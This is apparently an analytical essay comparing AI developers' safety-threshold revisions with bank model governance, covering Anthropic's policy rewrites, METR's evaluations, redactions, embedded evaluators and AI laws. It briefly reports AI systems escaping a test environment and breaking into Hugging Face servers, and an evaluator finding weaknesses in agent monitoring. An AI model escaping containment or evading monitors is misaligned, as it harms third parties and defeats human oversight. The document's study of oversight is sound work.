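On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the first change in the table, replacing that threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that an earlier policy had used much the same test as the new one for the level above entry-level researcher. Anthropic also dropped its promise to produce a document, if a model crossed the lower threshold, arguing that it had reduced the risks from AI with harmful goals to acceptable levels.

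This sequence looks a lot like raising a limit as the measured risk approaches it. But Anthropic had already agreed to write a sabotage risk report for every new system clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced the model. So it was already doing much of what the threshold required. Version 3.0 was also a complete rewrite, which the company can hardly have started on February 10.

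The two later changes are more technical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Two years of such progress is 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate, training becomes 81 times as effective in one year:

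yearly gain at double the rate = (normal yearly gain)²

The versions give different results if progress in AI would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without help from AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold.

| Version | Comparison | Gain needed | Actual gain | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Progress in 2018–2024, assumed to be 9 times a year | 81 | 9 | No |
| 3.1 | Progress without AI's help | 3² = 9 | 9 | Yes |
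| 3.4 | Both the above and the fastest past rate | 81 | 9 | No |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway improvement. It argued that if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is reasonable, and the July wording partly restored the historical comparison that Anthropic had dropped in April. An outsider can also estimate past progress more easily than the progress that would have happened without AI. But in the example, AI is responsible for half of all progress on the company's scale. Many people would call that a dramatic change in how a company does research, whatever the total speed. The July version also tightened the condition about the future, from a trend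 that "could lead" to even faster progress to one that seemed "likely to lead" to it.

Both July changes made the threshold harder to cross. They took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which Anthropic assessed risks in its August Risk Report. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the threshold by then, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The April version had made the threshold easier to cross in one respect, by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. This addition mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic relied on expectations about future systems in announcing that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

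In May 2026 the company also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, making it stricter in one way and narrower in another. Earlier in the year, the threshold covered AI that gave significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but only if the AI can stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, agreed that this path is the main danger but worried about looking only at it.

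Anthropic disclosed these changes much better than JPMorgan disclosed its new VaR model. It published marked-up versions, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section near the front on both reworded thresholds. Anthropic's descriptions of the changes still need checking against the policy's text. Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of the April changes significantly changed the policy's substance, but the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one on December 2, 2026.

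### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

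Anthropic already had a similar clause by then. Both clauses set out in advance how the required response can change, and the public announcement would make OpenAI's hard to use quietly. The weakness is that a developer compares its added risk with a world that a rival has already made more dangerous. Suppose the first developer to release a dangerous system without safeguards creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each later developer that does the same adds half a percentage point, because attackers already have one supplier. Four later developers can each truthfully say they added only a quarter as much risk as the first, but together they double the total to 4%.

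If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic now requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report without the board or the Trust.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

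OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a system for writing software, in February 2026 and treated it as having reached the High level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop an AI system from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had left them out. If so, OpenAI might have broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

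OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, as Fortune reported, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The two sides agreed on the High rating and on the release, but disagreed about what the framework required. OpenAI's reading of one sentence settled the matter, so the company did not need a new threshold, test or safeguard. That reading may well be what the people who wrote the sentence meant. Drafts or earlier decisions in which OpenAI applied the same reading would be good evidence of this. Without them, outsiders can see only that the company chose the less demanding reading of its own ambiguous text when a product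 was ready for release.

An AI developer could adopt the EU's rule for banks, which must choose the stricter class when they are unsure how to classify a model change. It could correct the wording later, when no release depends on it.

### A shared yardstick

A common numerical measure would leave each company less room for interpretation. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to measure ability with perplexity, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

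Perplexity measures how well a system predicts text. The system reads a passage and gives a probability to each next token, a word or part of a word. Then:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability given to the tokens that actually came next)

If a language model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. An outside body could calculate perplexity for any language model, using text that the developers had never seen. Perplexity has no pass mark, so it would still distinguish between systems that all get full marks on an exam.

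Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes AI systems capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success on practice tasks.

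The limit could then backfire like a fixed capital formula, which gives banks a reason to make riskier loans. If a limit counts only text prediction, a developer near it has a reason to make its models more capable in ways that don't improve text prediction. The developer would stay within the limit while the danger the limit was meant to control kept growing.

Even the calculation involves choices. Suppose two systems predict the same passage equally well overall, but the first divides it into 250 tokens and the second into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(250/200), or about 13.5, and looks much less capable. Measuring prediction per character removes this discrepancy, but the choice of passages still matters because a system can be excellent at predicting computer code and mediocre at predicting chemistry papers.

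Perplexity might work better as a check on other tests than as a replacement for them. If a developer's new biology test showed no increase in danger but its system's perplexity had fallen sharply, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy, much as a bank would if its internal VaR halved while its approved capital model stayed the same.

### Who made the changes, and when

The four questions about a bank's model change also apply to AI developers' changes to their own thresholds and tests: who proposed the change, when work on it began, who approved it, and whether anything else changed to match. The next table gives the timing of four of Anthropic's revisions, with all dates taken from the company's own documents.

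| Revision | What became less strict | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Frequency of tests, safety margin | Anthropic reports falling short of the old rules on the same day |
| May 14, 2025 | Protection against theft by insiders | First release that needed this protection, 8 days later |
| February 24, 2026 | Research threshold, promise to pause | Company calls the old research threshold hard to rule out, 14 days earlier |
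| July 8, 2026 | Research threshold | Date that the August Risk Report covers, 7 days later |

Anthropic changes its policy and makes releases often. It issued five versions of the policy in the first seven months of 2026 alone, so some were bound to fall near a release or a report. Four such cases would be suspicious at an organization that did either rarely. Anthropic's four are good evidence that it revises its policy while decisions under it are pending, but weaker evidence that the decisions caused the revisions.

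Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. They also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company responds to it. A bank with the same arrangement would let the executives who decide whether to cut a position also propose the new limit. The AI company's board must approve any policy change, which is a real check if its members know enough to refuse. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, but its role in policy changes is only advisory.

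The published record shows when each version took effect, but not when someone first proposed the change or whether work on it sped up before a release. For the July rewording, Anthropic wrote only that issues had "come up in discussion". Investigators at JPMorgan needed internal emails to answer such questions, and nobody has had a reason to demand them from AI developers.

In February 2026, Anthropic raised the research threshold and at the same time weakened the response to crossing it. Regular Risk Reports partly made up for this. Adding the equivalent of a parallel run would take very little work: for a year after a change, a developer would apply both the old and new wording to each system and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the revision had changed which side of a threshold a system was on.

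Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or get around it some other way, if a system that seems harmless crosses it. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous system as over the threshold even if it is technically below. He thinks companies should sometimes keep to a rule even when they believe it is mistaken, because rationalizing is easy in a rush to release, and he wants much stronger reasons for changes made in response to a pending event. But he doesn't want to forbid such changes, because a company that could never relax a rule would avoid writing strict ones.

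### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A trading desk records a profit or loss every day, so a bank can find out within months that it has halved its VaR by mistake. AI developers have no comparable record to backtest against, because their thresholds concern catastrophes that have not happened. A bank that goes 250 days without an exception can be 95% confident that the daily chance of one is below about 1.2%, while a developer that releases ten systems without a catastrophe can be 95% confident only that the chance per release is below about 26%. The developer's figure also assumes that every release carries the same risk, although each system is more capable than the last.

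A developer can check some intermediate predictions, such as whether outside testers get past a safeguard it had judged secure. These checks are useful, but they test the safeguards more than the threshold.

The tests also stop working as systems improve. VaR has no upper limit, but a test on which a system gets nearly everything right cannot show how much more the system could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have reached this point. Suppose a test can measure ability up to 60 on some scale and the danger begins at 100. A score of 40 is reassuring, but a score of 60 could mean an ability of 60 or 150. The developer then has to find a new test when the answer matters most, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change was necessary or just convenient.

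Different measures can also give different results, as banks' risk models do in a crisis. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company uses internally. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a lead that Mowshowitz estimates at about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates a system built for research. The choice of measure would matter a great deal for the research threshold, and a reasonable person could defend either one.

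AI developers' limits are also less certain than banks'. A bank's directors can use decades of market data to decide how much money they are prepared to lose. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds in 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. One threshold concerned AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a signal for further testing instead. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

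A correction like that could come from a company learning about a new danger or from one that found its early promises inconvenient. Later losses can eventually help to separate the two explanations when a bank changes a VaR model, but when a company changes an AI threshold, outsiders have to rely mostly on the reasons it gave at the time and on whether anyone independent could examine them.

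## Outside evaluators at AI developers

AI developers have started to let a few outsiders see the internal evidence behind their risk assessments. The fullest example so far is an evaluation by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerning the research threshold that Anthropic reworded in July 2026. METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated its progress, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence readers needed to check METR's conclusions.

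### A figure just below two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its systems as of July 15. AI can meet the research threshold by doubling the pace at which the company's systems improve. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote there that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it would have been more informative to call the result roughly two.

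The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the limit. This is much like a bank reporting that its VaR was below a $12 million limit when the figure was $11.8 million and could easily be wrong by $1 million or more. Anthropic could have published its uncertainty without revealing anything about how it trains its systems.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July systems was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations also leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. They disagreed mainly about how much of its uncertainty Anthropic should have shared with the public.

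METR had been harsher about the previous report, concluding in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claims about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

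### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI systems, mostly for analysing the data.

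The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR divided the score's rate of increase since October 2025 by its earlier rate. For example, if the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
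| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' systems included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier systems may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its systems to the tests less than its rivals do.

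These data can't show whether Anthropic is above a threshold of two. If the main estimate is treated as a probability distribution centered on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much a developer could change the result by choosing among defensible methods, as a bank in breach of its limit can with its volatility estimate.

Access to the newest unreleased systems raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released systems could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased systems make that argument much harder to sustain.

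METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This bears on the threshold because, under Anthropic's July wording, progress must be twice the fastest past pace and also twice the pace the company would expect without AI's help. Suppose the past pace is 1 and the current pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then:

pace without AI = 1 + 20% × (2 − 1) = 1.2

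pace needed = 2 × 1.2 = 2.4

Anthropic could therefore be moving at exactly twice its past pace and still fall short on the second comparison. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but her summary of the threshold uses only the comparison with the past. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

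She also shows why the pace of progress is a very different measure from researchers' productivity. Assume that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, then:

speed-up in discoveries = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Cotra estimates that discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because computing power also contributes to progress directly. That would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, or perhaps ten times once they have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, although METR had already warned about relying on such self-reports. A developer could truthfully describe the same situation as a twelvefold speed-up in researchers' work or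 a twofold speed-up in overall progress, so a threshold has to specify which one it applies to.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes forecasts for future systems, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI was causing most of the acceleration.

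Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a record of which training changes worked best would help any rival, including careless ones, and faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But the most convincing evidence of acceleration will often be evidence of what caused it, so this reason could justify withholding more as a developer gets closer to the threshold. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the same information is commercially valuable. Both motives would lead to much the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

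Developers don't always need to withhold so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions METR noted in the text, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. But METR was studying whether agents might act against their developers' wishes, which it could probably do with fewer details about how the companies train their systems.

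The full evidence might not have given readers a clear answer. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to obtain the complete version, by subpoena if necessary. Like METR, bank supervisors read documents that the public never sees, but they can order a bank to change its model, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

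### A threshold met on expectations

Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its expectations for later systems and its "overall rate of progress", and not on the performance of its current ones. Zinner compared the successive filings:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
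| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, on the basis of expectations |

On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released system, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. This is compatible with the other statement, which concerns the direction of the whole company rather than a single system.

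There is a good argument for counting expectations. Test scores show how productive research was some months ago, when the company was developing the systems it is now testing. A developer that waits for the scores to double may have to decide on safeguards after the acceleration has happened. A bank similarly looks ahead when it calculates how a large trade would change its VaR before making the trade.

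The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future systems it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic used its judgement to declare a threshold met, which is less suspicious than declaring one not met. But the declaration had much milder consequences for Anthropic than a breach has for a trading desk, because Anthropic's policy no longer requires a pause. Investors may even have welcomed it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals unless AI helps to build its own successors.

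The declaration also exposed an ambiguity in the policy. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If the company crosses the threshold because of systems it has not built yet, it could argue that none of its present models is highly capable, so no review is required. Elsewhere, however, the policy includes external review among the measures Anthropic plans to take at this threshold. Under the stricter reading, the next Risk Report would need a review.

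### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it in other ways. The table compares Anthropic's rules for required external reviews with the recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Anthropic's policy | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Both sides agree terms on independence in advance |
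| What can the evaluator see? | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | The same systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work |
| Who controls publication? | The evaluator, except for confidential information | The evaluator, with a narrow right for the developer to redact |
| Who has to respond? | Nobody | The developer, in a published plan |

The policy doesn't specify who pays for the review. It bars reviewing organizations and individual reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals can't be close relatives or partners of anyone at the company. Anthropic also says it will avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies.

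The Trust's power to approve reviewers is a useful check, but a reviewer who receives only the Risk Report has to rely on the company to include the right evidence. METR's autumn assessment went much further because METR staff could see internal data and question the people who produced it.

Another weakness is that Anthropic may already have acted on its own assessment by the time a critical review appears. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. The outside reviewer gets the report up to a week after the board does, and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board looks at the report, but it has not promised this.

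The August report didn't fall under the rule for required reviews, and METR's review came out 83 days after Anthropic published the report. By then, the July systems described in the report were 113 days old. If progress was running at twice its past pace, Anthropic had made progress in those 113 days that would previously have taken more than seven months.

In a separate yearly review, an outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review could reveal a missed deadline or a report sent to the wrong people, but by design the reviewer doesn't judge whether the company's conclusions were right.

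Payment is only part of the problem. METR also relies on AI developers for access and for free use of their systems, and a developer that disliked a review could decline to invite METR back. So far, this dependence hasn't obviously made METR timid. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and got much deeper access three months later. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what a less tolerant company would do.

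### Evaluators in the building

Most outside evaluators have tested AI systems through the same kind of connection customers use. Such testing can show what a system is able to do, but not whether a developer notices when its own AI agents misbehave. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with roughly an employee's access.

METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks trying to get past some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which AI systems had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had six days on site. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and had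 to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues note that only Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, and that the heads of xAI and Microsoft supported the idea more generally.

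The evidence since then is mixed. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic best demonstrate what an embedded evaluator can learn, but that work began in August, before the promises. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Anthropic has also worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. To carry out the reviews required by Anthropic's policy, such a business would first have to show that it had no financial interest in the company. They also report tensions over what evaluators may publish.

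Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay at AI developers permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators would start by examining how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its systems pursue the goals it intended. They would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved problems to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators could go to a government agency if the company still did nothing.

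The process for escalating an evaluator's question needs deadlines. Credit Suisse also had a procedure for dealing with breaches, and the Archegos breach stayed on its list for 169 days. A written rule might give the responsible employee a week to answer and the board another two weeks, after which the evaluator could go to the agency. The rule should also name someone who can hold back a release while the question is open. Otherwise the developer could release the system before the question reaches the agency and still comply with the rule.

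Kalkar and colleagues are much more worried about embedding. They argue that developers still decide what outsiders assess, who does it and what they may publish, so the practice could make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal. Evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may also come to share their assumptions. This danger is real, but the weaknesses METR found in March would have been very hard to find from outside. A sensible compromise would be to keep the access but have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

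### Licensed verifiers and a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues examine a proposal for independent verification organizations, expert bodies licensed to check AI systems against set criteria. A separate body would decide which organizations qualify and whether they still meet the standard. Each finding would apply only to one version of a system and one use. A new version would need another review, because an update could make a hospital's chatbot unsafe even if the old version had passed.

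They also consider separating who pays from who evaluates, through a common fund that pays qualified organizations. The Gujarat trial used a central pool for the same reason. A fund would help most where developers hire and pay their evaluators. It would have changed little in METR's case, because METR took no fee and Anthropic's influence came from its control over access and redactions. AI evaluators would therefore also need a right to enter the company and a neutral person to settle disputes over redactions.

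Licensing carries its own risk of capture. If the licensing body takes most of its experts and ideas from AI companies, it may approve only evaluators those companies are comfortable with. Political appointees could also favour evaluators who share their views about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the second problem by having lawmakers, not the evaluators, decide which risks to regulate. They work partly for organizations that specialize in AI evaluation, and METR and its peers would also gain from more demand for their services, so the people with the most experience of the subject usually have a stake in it.

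Developers also have practical objections. Evaluators inside a company will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a rival. Answering evaluators' questions also takes up engineers' time. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the delay but not remove it.

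The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. If evaluators did the same for four questions at five developers twice a year, they would need:

4 × 5 × 2 × 27.5 = 1,100 person-weeks

That is the work of about 24 full-time people. An AI developer employs far more, but evaluators need to understand how developers train advanced systems, and developers want to hire the same people. Permanent teams covering more subjects would need many more of them. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

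### What the law requires

Laws could give outside evaluators the right to take measurements without a developer's invitation. Most current and forthcoming AI laws deal mainly with disclosure and let developers choose the tests and thresholds.

| Law or arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who sets the threshold | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, but the European Commission can run its own evaluation | Mainly the developer | Information about the model and its risks, to the Commission |
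| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | A safety framework, to the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | A safety framework, to the public |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A safety framework, to the public |
| US voluntary framework | The government, if the developer gives it access | Not public | Early access to the model, for the government |

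The EU's powers are the strongest. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act on a result that a developer disputes. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues.

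California and New York rely more on publicity. A developer has to publish a framework and can face consequences for not following it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, but it can write a lenient test into it. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state recognize verification organizations, though Kalkar and colleagues note that no developer has to use one. Connecticut has gone a little further with a pilot that lets up to five such organizations assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.

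The US government's arrangement is formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. A public authority can evidently stop the use of an AI system in practice, though the government hasn't published a test or threshold that developers could use to predict when it will do so.

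Congress is considering a more formal system. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would have bodies licensed through the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months. A separate draft would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing.

Illinois already has a law that will require large developers, starting in 2028, to have an independent auditor check every year that they have complied with it. The developers will still hire the auditors themselves, much as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.
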